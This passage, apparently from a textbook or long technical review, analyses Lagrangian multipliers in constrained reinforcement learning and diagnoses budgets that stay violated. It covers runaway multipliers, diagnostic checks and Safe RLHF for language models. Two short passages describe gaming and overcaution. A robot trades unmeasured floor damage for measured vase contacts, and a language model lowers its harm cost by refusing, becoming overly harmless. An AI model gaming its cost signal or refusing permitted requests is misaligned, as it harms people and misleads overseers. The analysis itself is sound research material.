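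At that weight, walking would probably have scored better than standing still, but the robot didn't learn to walk. Standing still scores 0 − 0.003 × 61, or about −0.18 per step. The constrained version of the method found a gait that reached 0.55 metres per second on 143 watts, which would score up to 0.5 − 0.003 × 143, or about 0.07. A plausible explanation is that the penalty on power applies from the robot's first clumsy attempts, well before it has learned to turn that power into speed. The gap between the best policy for a given λ and the policy that training finds can therefore matter more than the limit itself, and several features of gradient-based learning widen the gap as λ grows.

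### Larger steps

The gradient of the fixed-λ objective is ∇J_r − λ∇J_c. Plain gradient ascent changes the policy's parameters by this gradient times a learning rate. If the reward and cost gradients both have length 1, raising λ from 1 to 50 makes the cost part of the step 50 times longer and leaves the reward part unchanged. A gradient describes the objective only near the current parameters, so a step that long can change the objective quite differently from the gradient's estimate. Stooke and colleagues warn that a large λ can destabilise learning in this way.

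Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) tested how the learning rate interacts with the multiplier λ in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. On a simulated driving task, SafetyCarRun, they fixed λ at 1 or 5 and compared learning rates of 0.0006 and 0.0003, with five runs each. At λ = 1 the higher rate was better, and the lower one left the policy over its cost budget of 10. At λ = 5 the lower rate was better. A learning rate tuned at the start of training may therefore be wrong by the time the multiplier has risen.

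Their analysis explains the direction of the effect. Suppose the reward gradient changes by at most L_R per unit of movement in the parameters, and the cost gradient by at most L_C. The combined gradient then changes by at most

L(λ) = L_R + λL_C

A safe step is shorter when the gradient changes faster. Chen and colleagues derive two bounds on the error that remains after a policy update. A learning rate of 1/(2L(λ)) minimises one, and a rate of μ/(2L(λ)²) minimises the other, where μ measures how strongly the objective curves. The derivation assumes that the objective has the shape of a single smooth bowl in the policy's parameters. They acknowledge that this is generally untrue in reinforcement learning, so the derivation is better evidence for lowering the rate as λ rises than for either exact formula.

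Estimating L_R and L_C takes a lot of computation, so in practice the paper uses learning rates of 0.001/(λ + 3) and 0.015/(λ + 6)². The linear rule halves the learning rate between λ = 1 and λ = 5, consistent with the paper's experiment, and reduces it to about 0.00002 at λ = 50.

They tested how sensitive the rules are on SafetyCarRun by multiplying each rule, and a constant learning rate, by eight different factors from 0.2 to 4. Averaged over the eight settings, the return was 514 for the constant rate, 529 for the linear rule and 531 for the quadratic rule. The standard deviation between settings fell from 41 to about 15 with either rule. The average costs, in the same order, were 9.0, 11.0 and 9.9, so the linear rule's extra return came with a small violation. Both rules made the results less sensitive to the choice of learning rate, but neither improved both return and cost.

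### What the 1/(1 + λ) rescaling repairs

Stooke and colleagues keep the step size under control by dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ. The policy gradient becomes:

∇L = (∇J_r − λ∇J_c) / (1 + λ)

For plain gradient ascent, this rescaling is the same as dividing the learning rate by 1 + λ, which is Chen and colleagues' linear rule with 1 in place of 3. If both gradients have length 1 and λ = 50, the reward part of the step has length 0.02 and the cost part 0.98, compared with 1 and 50 without rescaling. The rescaling fixes the step size because the combined step can no longer grow with λ.

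Rescaling does not change the balance between the two goals, so cost still has 50 times as much influence as reward. It also slows reward learning in absolute terms, because the reward part of each step shrinks by a factor of 51. If λ rises because the budget is infeasible, rescaled training is stable but optimises almost nothing except cost.

Under the quadratic rule, the cost part of the step also shrinks once λ is large. Its effective rate, λ × 0.015/(λ + 6)², is about 42 times smaller at λ = 1,000 than at λ = 5. A runaway multiplier would therefore slow learning on both goals almost to a stop.

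Many descriptions of the method omit the rescaling. PPO works with advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both combine the reward and cost advantages as A_R − λA_C, with no division. This omission is often less dangerous than it looks, because many PPO implementations scale the combined advantage to a standard deviation of 1, and the widely used Adam optimiser divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. Either step removes most of λ's effect on the step size without changing the balance between reward and cost. But at its default settings, Adam's average covers roughly the last thousand steps, so a sudden jump in λ can still produce oversized steps for a while.

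### Noise in the cost estimate

Training estimates both gradients from a limited number of episodes. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, with variances σ_r² and σ_c², the variance of the combined estimate is

σ_r² + λ²σ_c²

Suppose the reward gradient has length 1 and the cost gradient estimated from a typical batch has an error of length 1. At λ = 50, the cost term's error is 50 times as large as the reward gradient. Reducing the error to the size of the reward gradient would take 2,500 times as many episodes, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of episodes. Rescaling the update by 1 + λ doesn't help, because it divides both the reward gradient and the error by 51 and leaves their ratio unchanged.

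Convergence proofs also have to account for this noise. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) bounds the size of the policy-gradient estimate by a quantity proportional to 1 + λ, so the bound on its variance grows with the square of 1 + λ. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the gradient for updating λ usually doesn't have this problem, because it needs only an estimate of the cost. The updates to λ can therefore stay accurate while the policy-gradient estimate gets worse. Both papers restrict λ to keep the variance finite, and Ganai and colleagues also need an upper limit on λ in their proof.

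The noise does most harm where reward should act as a tie-break. At a smooth minimum of cost, the true cost gradient is zero, so reward alone should determine the update. But the estimated cost gradient is rarely zero, and λ multiplies its error. The policy then drifts at random among policies of nearly equal cost instead of moving towards the one with the highest return.

However, if no episode in a batch incurs any cost, the sampled costs add no noise, so reward can guide learning even at λ = 1,000. This helps a robot that can avoid every hazard. It doesn't help when the budget is infeasible and neither costs nor the budget can be negative, because even the lowest-cost policy then has an expected cost above zero. Some episodes will keep incurring cost, and unless the amount is always the same, the noise will persist while λ keeps growing.

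### Value estimates that go stale

The critic in an actor-critic method predicts future reward. The simplest way to add a penalty is to train one critic on r − λc, as Tessler and colleagues did. The correct prediction then changes whenever λ does. Suppose the expected future reward from some state is 10 and the expected future cost is 20. At λ = 5, the correct value is 10 − 5 × 20 = −90. If λ rises by 0.5 per update, the correct value ten updates later is −190, even if the robot's behaviour hasn't changed. A critic that lags behind these changes will compare actions using an outdated λ.

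A large multiplier also makes the critic's estimates less precise relative to the reward. At λ = 500 the value of the same state is −9,990, so a 1% error in the critic's estimate is about 100, or ten times the remaining reward.

Because λ may change rapidly, Stooke and colleagues train separate critics for reward and cost and combine their predictions using the current λ. This removes the staleness, since neither prediction depends on λ, but it doesn't restore the precision. A cost critic that predicts 20 with an error of 1% is off by 0.2, and multiplying by a λ of 500 gives an error of 100 again. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) describes a related difficulty for policies that improve their actions by following the slopes of the two critics. Early in training, these slopes are noisy and irregular and can pull actions in many poor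 directions.

Bohez and colleagues minimise a cost, such as power, while requiring a minimum reward, so their multiplier weights the reward rather than the cost. An untrained robot earns too little reward, so the multiplier rises until the robot has learned the task. If learning takes a long time, the multiplier can become very large, and so can the critic's combined output. They report that this can make learning unstable, because actor-critic methods that represent the policy explicitly are especially sensitive to large values and to swings in them.

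Their remedy is to weight the constrained quantity by λ/(1 + λ) and the other by 1/(1 + λ), as in the rescaling that Stooke and colleagues published a year later. They also limit the multiplier's range so that the smaller weight never falls below a chosen minimum, and they start training with the multiplier at its maximum. In one experiment, a real robot arm had to reach a target while keeping a cube visible to a camera 95% of the time. For about the first 200 training steps, almost all the weight was on visibility. Once the arm met the visibility requirement, the weight shifted to roughly 80% on reaching and 20% on visibility, and reaching performance levelled off after about 2,500 steps.

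An extreme initial multiplier was therefore compatible with a good final policy. The requirement was attainable, and the multiplier could fall once the arm had met it. However, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to the Safety Gym benchmark, states that a higher initial multiplier makes exploration safer but may interfere with completing the task.

### Is a runaway multiplier a maximal penalty?

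Economists have long debated penalties unrelated to the harm done. In *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), Gary Becker assumed that people weigh the gain from an offence against the expected punishment, which for a fine is the probability of detection times its amount. A government can set an expected fine of $100 by detecting every offence and charging $100, or by detecting one in a hundred and charging $10,000. Policing is expensive, while collecting a larger fine costs little more. If offenders care only about the expected amount, the cheapest policy is to detect offences rarely and set every fine at the most an offender can pay.

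George Stigler objected to uniformly severe penalties in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). A thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000. Penalties have to rise with the seriousness of the offence, because otherwise nothing deters an offender from committing a worse one. Stigler called this extra deterrent *marginal deterrence*.

A runaway multiplier resembles Becker's maximal fine, but it also resembles several other devices in constrained optimisation:

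| Device | What sets its size | Does a larger violation cost more? | Can it fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum fine | The statute or the offender's wealth | No, if every offence carries the maximum | Only if the law changes |
| Large hand-set penalty | The designer | Yes, if the cost is graded | Not during training |
| Infinite penalty | The exact minimum over λ | No | Yes, to zero once the policy is within budget |
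| Strict priority for cost | The designer's ranking of goals | Yes, if the cost is graded | No |
| Runaway multiplier | Step size and accumulated violation | Yes, if the cost is graded | Yes, if the policy gets below the budget |

The penalty most resembles the maximal fine in its scale. When the budget is infeasible, training for twice as long roughly doubles the penalty for a collision, though the collision does no more damage than before. A multiplier without a cap has no maximum, so the penalty is literally maximal only when the software caps λ and λ has reached that cap.

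Both penalties also apply only to what somebody measures. Suppose a cost signal counts contacts with a vase but not damage to the floor. Scratching the floor then adds no penalty at any λ. At λ = 5, the robot will scratch the floor to avoid one contact with the vase if the detour loses less than 5 units of return. At λ = 1,000, it will do so for any loss below 1,000. As the multiplier grows, more ways of swapping measured harm for unmeasured harm become worthwhile.

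Becker's fine, however, is high to make up for rare detection, so the *expected* fine can still match the harm. A simulator's cost signal normally registers every unsafe step, so λ is already the expected penalty per unit of cost. If a sensor missed 99 unsafe steps in 100, Becker's substitution would work exactly, because an agent that maximises expected return is indifferent to risk. A λ of 5,000 on the recorded steps would give the same objective as a λ of 50 on all of them. But the penalty for one unsafe step would have a standard deviation of about 500 around its mean of 50, which would make the noise problem much worse.

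The multiplier also responds to average cost, whereas a court fines a particular person for a particular act. Ten episodes with a cost of 10 each raise λ as much as nine with zero cost and one with a cost of 100. The multiplier can fall again, as it did for the robot arm, but it never does under an infeasible budget. A runaway multiplier therefore behaves more like a statutory penalty than its update rule suggests.

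### Does the worse violation still cost more?

Whether Stigler's objection applies depends on the cost signal. If the cost is the number of unsafe steps, the penalty is λ for one step and 10λ for ten, so marginal deterrence grows with λ. If the cost is a yes-or-no flag for the whole episode, a robot that has touched one vase has already incurred the full penalty and can break the rest without adding to it. Raising λ then strengthens only the deterrent against the first contact.

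Many cost signals fall between a flag and a fully graded cost. In Safety Gym each unsafe step has a cost of 1, so the total cost of a contact depends on how long it lasts but not on how violent it is. Training code can also turn a graded cost into a flag by accident. If it clips the penalised reward at −10, then at λ = 50 steps with costs of 1 and 3 both receive −10. At λ = 2 they would have received −2 and −6, ignoring the reward for the step.

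Ganai and colleagues criticise an earlier method, on grounds very close to Stigler's, for measuring a trajectory only by its worst violation. Under that measure, a robot with violations of 5, 3 and 3 scores the same as one with a single violation of 5, so training gives it no credit for avoiding the smaller violations, however many there are. Ganai and colleagues instead use the discounted sum of costs, which reflects both how severe the violations are and how often they occur.

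Under an infinite penalty, a policy scores minus infinity whether it exceeds the budget by 1 or by 100, so the learner has no incentive to reduce a violation unless it eliminates it. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that exact minimisation over λ produces this abrupt switch from no penalty to an infinite one even when the cost estimates are exact. Dual ascent changes λ in small steps, so λ is finite at every update and the policy that is over by 1 still scores better than the one that is over by 100, unless the latter earns enough extra reward to compensate.

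A strict priority ordering keeps marginal deterrence, but the result depends on which quantity comes first. A designer could rank policies by their *violation*, counting any cost within budget as zero, and break ties by reward. The compliant policy with the highest return would then win, as in the original constrained problem, and if no policy complied, the one with the smallest violation would win. A very large λ gives priority to *cost* instead. With a budget of 25 and λ = 1,000, the learner would give up 999 units of return to lower its cost from 20 to 19, even though the designer had declared a cost of 25 acceptable. If the learner can get its cost below 25, λ will start to fall, but until it has fallen far enough, the learner will keep giving up return for cost reductions the designer didn't ask for.

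### Where the penalty is hidden

Before a constrained training run starts, a reviewer can read the reward function, the cost function, the budget, the initial multiplier and the step size, but not the penalty that will shape the final policy. With a step size of 0.05 and an average violation of 20, λ reaches 1,000 after 1,000 updates. A reviewer who would probably question a reward function that subtracted 1,000 for every unsafe step may still approve a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode, even if it leads to the same objective. Ramirez and colleagues' accountability argument for budgets fails in this case.

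The penalty is hidden only because nobody wrote it down. Most software can record λ, and anyone with the cost at every update can reconstruct it from the update rule. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* plots the mean multiplier for each episode on its training tasks. The mean peaks between a quarter and a half of the multiplier's upper limit, then slowly declines. The curve shows that the average multiplier was not simply stuck at the limit, which final scores for return and cost would not reveal.

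Dividing by 1 + λ, a usual repair, makes a runaway multiplier harder to notice. Without this rescaling, a λ of 1,000 tends to show up as a huge loss or an unstable policy. With it, both can look normal. Stooke and colleagues plot λ/(1 + λ) instead of λ in one figure. On that scale, a multiplier that has settled at 50 appears as 0.98 and one that has passed 5,000 and is still growing appears as 0.9998, so the two curves are almost indistinguishable.

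A designer can also write the fallback into the objective. In the deterministic version of Ganai and colleagues' method, the policy maximises reward at zero cost from every starting state where zero cost is achievable, and minimises cumulative cost from the rest. This second behaviour is close to what a runaway multiplier produces, but it follows from a rule that a reviewer can read before training begins.

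## Why a cost budget stays violated, and how to tell

A cost budget can stay violated even when some policy would meet it. Training may fail to find that policy, the cost estimate may be wrong, or the multiplier may change faster than the policy can learn. Relaxing the budget is the right response only when no policy can meet it, so a designer needs to find the cause of a persistent violation.

A reported violation rate rarely shows why a cost budget stays violated. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested five methods on an advertising platform, where an automatic bidder had to maximise advertisers' payments while meeting each advertiser's target return on investment. In four weeks, no method brought the violation rate below 17%. Some targets may have been unattainable, or one policy update a week may have been too few to learn from,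 and the violation rate is compatible with either explanation.

### No policy complies, or training finds none

Suppose a simulator starts half the episodes with the robot inside a hazard zone, 30 steps from the edge. Even a robot that leaves by the shortest path and never enters another hazard averages 15 unsafe steps per episode. No policy can meet a budget of 10, so λ grows at least linearly for as long as training continues.

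λ can grow in the same way when a compliant policy exists but the learner cannot produce it. A network with no input for the position of a moving obstacle cannot learn to steer around it. Another network might be able to represent the detour but never discover it, just as the Minitaur never learned to walk with a weight of 0.003 on power.

Ma and colleagues trained simulated robots to move forward at an average speed of at most 1.5. With PPO and a single multiplier, HalfCheetah finished at 1.63. The budget was feasible, since a robot that stands still meets any speed limit, so the training caused the violation.

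They also used Point-Button, a Safety Gym task in which a robot has to reach buttons among fixed and moving obstacles, with a limit of 10% unsafe steps. CPO finished with 13.2% unsafe steps, while their own method finished with 6.4%. A single policy that meets a budget shows that the budget is feasible, whichever method produced the policy.

### Starting states that no policy can make safe

If the hazard-zone simulator has a budget of 20 instead of 10, the robot can meet it on average. Every episode that starts inside the zone still exceeds 20, but lower costs in the other episodes offset the excess, so these violations can't be detected from a single multiplier.

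Ma and colleagues designed Feasible Actor-Critic for this situation, using a network that outputs a multiplier λ(s) for each state. A critic predicts the future cost from each state in the stored experience. The update changes the network's weights to raise λ(s) if the prediction exceeds d and to lower it if the prediction is below d. The policy then trains with a different penalty in each state.

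The proof that λ(s) diverges at infeasible states requires a minimum violation and also treats each λ(s) as a separate number. A network shares its weights between states, so raising λ at an infeasible state also changes it at similar feasible states, and updates at those states can keep λ low at the infeasible one. The proof therefore fits a table of separate multipliers better than the network that Ma and colleagues trained.

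The safe starting states in their emergency-braking task are known, because the car can stop in time only if the square of its speed is at most ten times its distance from the obstacle. They trained a policy with a single multiplier to avoid collisions while braking as little as possible, then started the car from 10,000 combinations of distance and speed. The starts from which it avoided a collision matched the known safe ones poorly. This is evidence against the single multiplier, but it doesn't show that the multiplier network does better, because they did not train one on this task.

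Their evidence that the network indicates feasibility comes from two Safety Gym episodes, with three frames from each. On these tasks, they used a gradient-based threshold of 2, above which they counted the multiplier as infinite and the state as infeasible. In the Point-Button episode, λ(s) exceeds 2 while moving blocks are in the way, and the robot turns and waits. λ(s) drops once the blocks have moved on and reaches zero as the robot approaches its destination.

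These outputs are plausible, but they don't prove that the first state was infeasible. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a discounted budget of 10, a robot exceeds the budget if its next 11 steps are all unsafe. The frames don't show whether some other policy could have avoided this. A threshold based on an average is also a poor limit for individual states, because a feasible state with a steep trade-off between reward and cost can need a much larger multiplier.

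The results on compliance are stronger. Ma and colleagues ran 100 test episodes each on Point-Button and the driving task Car-Goal, and counted the episodes in which more than 10% of steps were unsafe.

| Method | Point-Button: return | Point-Button: episodes over the limit | Car-Goal: return | Car-Goal: episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 17.1 | 3 | 7.5 | 8 |
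| TRPO with one multiplier | 18.8 | 52 | 12.5 | 69 |
| PPO with one multiplier | 20.5 | 66 | 11.0 | 47 |
| CPO | 25.7 | 73 | 18.6 | 77 |

Part of this improvement probably comes from a lower average cost. Feasible Actor-Critic averaged about 6% unsafe steps, compared with 10% to 12% for the single-multiplier methods. A single multiplier with a tighter budget would also leave fewer episodes over the limit, so it would have been a fairer comparison.

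Ganai and colleagues later built the distinction between feasible and infeasible states into the objective. Work from 2026 combines a multiplier network with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty on violation.

### Errors in the cost estimate

Dual ascent compares the estimated cost with a fixed budget, so the estimate has to be accurate in absolute terms. Wu and colleagues contrast this with reward estimates, which can be far from the truth and still improve the policy if they rank the actions correctly. If the true cost is just below the budget but the estimate is just above it, λ rises even though the policy is within budget.

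Suppose the budget is 25 and the cost estimate is always 8 too low. λ stops rising once the estimate reaches 25, when the true cost is 33. The multiplier is too low and the violation persists, even though λ levels off just as it would if the budget were met. If the estimate is instead 8 too high, λ settles only when the true cost falls to 17, so the multiplier is too high and the robot gives up return unnecessarily. With the same overestimate, if the lowest reachable true cost is 20, the estimate never falls below 28 and λ grows without limit even though the budget is feasible.

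Wu and colleagues found that off-policy methods, which reuse data from earlier versions of the policy, tend to underestimate cost. While λ is positive, training pushes the policy toward actions with low estimated cost, including actions whose estimates are low by chance. If ten actions each have a true cost of 20, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest estimate averages about 17. The critic then learns from such estimates when it predicts the cost of earlier states, so the error can accumulate.

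They checked this on a version of Point-Button and on Hopper, a one-legged robot, using the off-policy algorithm SAC with a multiplier. During training, they compared the critic's estimate with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policies complied poorly with the budget.

One remedy is to train several cost critics and use the mean of their predictions plus k times the standard deviation. Without this margin (k = 0), the otherwise complete method never reached a policy that met the cost budget on two of the three tasks in the comparison. A large k can reduce the return because it makes the cost estimate too high.

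Unbiased noise does less harm because its errors largely average out over many updates, but the error from a mismatch of units persists. Ma and colleagues convert their limit of 10% unsafe steps into a discounted budget of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 by assuming that unsafe steps are spread evenly over the episode. In an episode of 1,000 steps, 100 unsafe steps make up 10% whenever they occur, but their discounted cost is about 63 if they all come at the start and less than 0.01 if they all come at the end. A policy can therefore meet the limit on unsafe steps and still drive λ upwards, or exceed the limit without raising λ.

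### A multiplier that outruns the policy

A policy that learns slowly can drive λ far above its optimum, as the three-policy robot did, and the step size determines how far. If the policy needs 500 updates to learn a safe route and exceeds the budget by 20 at each update until then, λ reaches 500 with a step size of 0.05 but only 5 with a step size of 0.0005. The violation should be temporary, but a λ of 500 can destabilise training so much that the policy never learns the safe route.

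To slow the multiplier down, Ma and colleagues update the policy every 4 gradient steps and the multiplier network every 12 on the Safety Gym tasks. They also delay training the multiplier network until the predicted cost is close to the budget. They report that these measures made training considerably more stable.

### What a proof of infeasibility looks like

Linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, has an exact test for infeasibility. In *Infeasibility detection with primal-dual hybrid gradient for large-scale linear programming*, Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2021) study an algorithm that alternates between updating a candidate solution and a multiplier for each constraint, much as dual ascent does. They prove that the difference between successive iterates always converges to a fixed vector. When the constraints are infeasible, this vector's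 multiplier components are a proof that no solution exists.

One of their examples has these constraints:

x₀ + 2x₁ ≤ 2
3x₀ + x₁ ≤ 2
x₀ + x₁ ≥ 2

Adding 0.4 times the first line to 0.2 times the second gives x₀ + x₁ ≤ 1.2, which contradicts the third line. The weights 0.4, 0.2 and 1 are called an infeasibility certificate. Anyone can check the contradiction by arithmetic, without knowing where the weights came from.

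On this problem, the candidate solution settles at the point with the smallest sum of squared violations, where x₀ is 0.4 and x₁ is about 0.93. It violates the three constraints by about 0.27, 0.13 and 0.67. Each iteration then raises each multiplier by the step size times the violation of its constraint, so the increases are in the ratio 0.4 to 0.2 to 1. These increases are therefore a certificate that no point satisfies all three constraints.

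The theorem requires step sizes small enough that an update never moves two starting points further apart, under a suitable measure of distance. Applegate and colleagues recommend checking at intervals whether the latest difference between iterates satisfies the conditions for a certificate of infeasibility, within a numerical tolerance. They declare the problem infeasible only if it does, not on the basis of growth alone. Because the differences can take a long time to settle, they also check the iterates divided by the number of iterations, and a similar average.

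A constrained Markov decision process with finitely many states and known transition probabilities is a linear program, so an infeasible one also has a certificate. It consists of a function V that satisfies

V(s) ≤ c(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] for every state s and action a

where s′ is the next state. Following this inequality from step to step shows that no policy can have an expected cost below V(s) when it starts from s. If the average of V over the starting states exceeds d, the budget is infeasible.

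Neural-network training doesn't produce such a function. The growth of λ supplies only the weight on the budget, a single positive number that can't be used to prove anything without V. A cost critic can't replace V because it predicts the cost of the current policy, not a lower limit on the cost of all policies. Even with a candidate for V, checking the inequality would require exact transition probabilities for every state and action, but the learner has only samples.

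The convergence theorem doesn't carry over either, because updates can move two almost identical networks apart until one policy walks and the other stands still. The average increase in λ per update may then settle at the violation of whichever policy training got stuck on, while sampling noise keeps the individual increases fluctuating.

### Language models with a learned harm cost

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a model fitted to people's comparisons of responses. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a separate cost model, fitted to judgements of harm. Its output is meant to be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B in three rounds, using PPO and a learned multiplier.

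Dai and colleagues would have preferred to keep the cost of every response at or below zero, but they constrained the average instead. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same average constraint, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that the stricter version is hard to solve with neural networks because it applies to every possible response. As with robots and their starting states, an average lets easy prompts offset difficult ones. If 90% of responses score −4 and 10% score 6, the average is −3, which meets the budget Dai and colleagues set for the second and third rounds.

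A language model can usually lower its cost by refusing to answer, so a moderate budget is probably feasible. But the budget is in the cost model's units. Under Dai and colleagues' fit, a score of −3 corresponds to an estimated 95% probability that the response is harmless. In the second and third rounds, they also penalised large scores while fitting the cost model, which pulls all scores towards zero and makes an average of −3 harder to reach. Retraining the cost model can therefore change whether a budget is feasible, even if the language model's possible responses stay the same.

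The cost model also makes mistakes. On test data, it correctly classified about 96% of responses as safe or unsafe in the first round and about 85% in the later rounds. Scoring new responses with the same cost model would not reveal these errors, but human judgements can. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's.

Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of λ instead of λ itself:

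ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_c − d)

Here α is the step size. The extra factor of λ makes growth accelerate, and the published formula sets no upper limit on λ. With the third-round settings, α = 0.04 and a starting λ of 1, a constant violation of 1 brings λ to 1.6 after 10 updates, 4.4 after 20, 38 after 26 and about 200,000 after 28. Ordinary dual ascent with the same step size would reach only 2.1 after 28 updates. λ falls much more slowly, taking about 25 updates to drop from 1 to 0.5 if the cost is 1 below the budget. Dai and colleagues also estimate cost with a moving average, so λ can keep rising for a while after the actual cost drops below the budget.

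This calculation describes what the formula allows, not what happened in their training. Dai and colleagues plotted λ alongside the moving average of cost for the first round, when the budget was 0 and α was 0.01. They don't give values for λ in the text, but they describe it as smaller once the model satisfies the constraint, as expected under a feasible budget. The plot doesn't cover the later rounds, which had a stricter budget and a step size four times as large.

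Later methods change parts of this design. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty, which cannot grow without bound but also gives no sign that a budget is infeasible. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* fine-tunes Pythia-70m, a much smaller language model, with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF and keeps the multiplier within a finite range. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades off reward and cost during text generation. It also describes HC-RLHF, a 2025 method that replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability.

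### Checks that separate the causes

The most informative check is to train a policy on cost alone to estimate the lowest reachable cost. If that policy averages less than d on new episodes, the budget is feasible, even if λ keeps growing in the main run. Linear-programming software can solve a similar auxiliary problem, but Applegate and colleagues wanted to avoid this because it roughly doubles the work.

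A policy trained only to minimize cost may exceed the budget even when the budget is feasible. For example, if the budget is 10 and the cost-only policy reaches 12, the lowest possible cost may still be 9. Repeating the training from several random starting points, trying another algorithm, or testing simple hand-written policies, such as standing still, can show that the budget is feasible. If a hand-written policy complies, one can train the network to imitate it. If imitation succeeds, the problem is probably exploration, and if it fails, the network may be unable to represent the policy. Sorting the cost-only policy's episodes by starting state can show whether the violations come from a few bad starts.

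To test the cost estimate, the designer should run new episodes with the policy held fixed, measure exactly the quantity that the budget limits, and compare the result with the estimate used in training. The number of episodes needed depends on how much their costs vary. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 20, the average of 100 episodes has a standard error of 2. With a budget of 25, an average of 33 is then a clear violation, but an average of 27 could easily be due to chance.

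To test whether λ moves too fast, one can freeze it at several values in turn and train at each until the cost levels off. If the cost falls below d at any of these values, the policy can comply when it has time to adapt. Moderate values are the best place to start, because a huge λ can itself prevent learning. There may be no value at which the cost settles exactly at d. The robot with two routes, for example, has a cost of 40 when λ is below 0.2 and 10 when it is above.

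Dai and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more made their language model too harmless at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the opposite, so the model did respond to the penalty. If the cost barely changed across such a range, the policy would probably be stuck or already close to the lowest cost it could reach.

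| Cause | Training on cost alone | New episodes | λ frozen at several values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy can meet the budget | Cost stays above d | Confirm the violation | Cost stays above d |
| Learner cannot find a compliant policy | Cost usually stays above d | Confirm the violation | Cost usually stays above d |
| Some starting states are unsafe | The same starts exceed d in every run | Violations cluster in those starts | The same starts exceed d |
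| Cost estimate is too low | New episodes are needed to confirm the result | True cost is above the estimate | Estimated cost can meet d while true cost exceeds it |
| Cost estimate is too high | New episodes are needed to confirm the result | True cost is below the estimate | True cost can meet d while estimated cost exceeds it |
| λ moves faster than the policy learns | Cost falls below d | Confirm the violation | Cost falls below d at some value |

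All these checks can give the same results whether the budget is infeasible or the learner cannot find a compliant policy. To tell which is true, the designer needs either a compliant policy from another source or an independent argument that none exists, such as one based on the braking car's stopping distance.

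## Overshoot, oscillation and PID control of the multiplier

Dual ascent sets λ from the whole history of violations, so λ lags behind the current violation. Suppose the cost exceeds the budget by 5, 10, 20, 10 and 5 on five successive updates. With a step size of 0.01, λ rises from zero to 0.05, 0.15, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.50. The violation peaks at the third update, but λ keeps rising through the fifth and falls only once the cost is below the budget.

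An *integral* controller responds to the running total of past errors. Stooke and colleagues pointed out that dual ascent is an integral controller whose error is the constraint violation. When the cost swings regularly above and below the budget, λ lags a quarter of a cycle behind it, so λ keeps rising while the cost falls towards the budget, and peaks when the cost reaches it. Stooke and colleagues show this lag in the training curves of the four-legged Doggo on a button-pressing task. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, still list the delay, and the oscillation and overshoot it can cause, among the main weaknesses of the Lagrangian method.

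### A weight on a spring

In 1988, Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, explained how the delay turns into oscillation. They minimise a function f(x) while keeping g(x) = 0. In constrained reinforcement learning, x would be the weights of the policy network, f would be −J_r and g would be J_c − d. If the gradient steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, x and λ follow two equations:

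ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ̇ = αg

A dot means a rate of change, and α corresponds to the step size of dual ascent. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

A weight on a spring obeys the same kind of equation. The last term acts as the spring and pulls x towards g = 0. The matrix A, which contains the second derivatives (curvature) of f and g, acts as friction, or *damping*. Platt and Barr prove that if A is positive definite, so that it resists motion in every direction, and x stays bounded, the system loses energy and settles at a point that satisfies the constraint.

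For the problem of minimising x²/2 subject to x = 1, the equation becomes ẍ + ẋ + α(x − 1) = 0, where α is the multiplier's learning rate, and x oscillates whenever α is above 1/4. With α = 4, x starts at 0, rises to about 1.44 and then oscillates around 1 with decreasing amplitude. Increasing α strengthens the pull towards x = 1 but doesn't add damping.

Where f and g are both linear, A is zero and nothing damps the oscillation. When Platt and Barr used the method to decode noisy signals with a linear objective, the system oscillated without settling until they added a quadratic penalty. Return and cost in a constrained Markov decision process are also linear in the visit frequencies, so the problem itself provides no damping when it is optimized over those frequencies. Return and cost are nonlinear in a neural network's weights, and A may damp motion in some directions and amplify it in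 others.

### Windup

Oscillation can occur only if the cost can cross the budget. When the cost stays above the budget for a long time, λ accumulates the violations and remains high after they end. Control engineers call this *windup*.

The three-policy robot shows how long this can last. It chooses among A (return 10, cost 10), B (return 6, cost 4) and C (return 0, cost 2), always following the best policy for the current λ. Suppose the designer mistakenly sets a budget of 1. λ has reached 3, so the robot follows C, which is over budget by 1. With η = 0.05, λ rises by 0.05 per update and goes from 3 to 53 in 1,000 updates.

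The designer then notices the mistake and changes the budget to 5. C is now 3 under budget, so λ falls by 0.15 per update and takes 334 updates to get back to 3. The robot earns nothing during those updates, although the best policy within the new budget earns 6.67. The robot then follows B for about 45 more updates before λ reaches its optimal value of 2/3.

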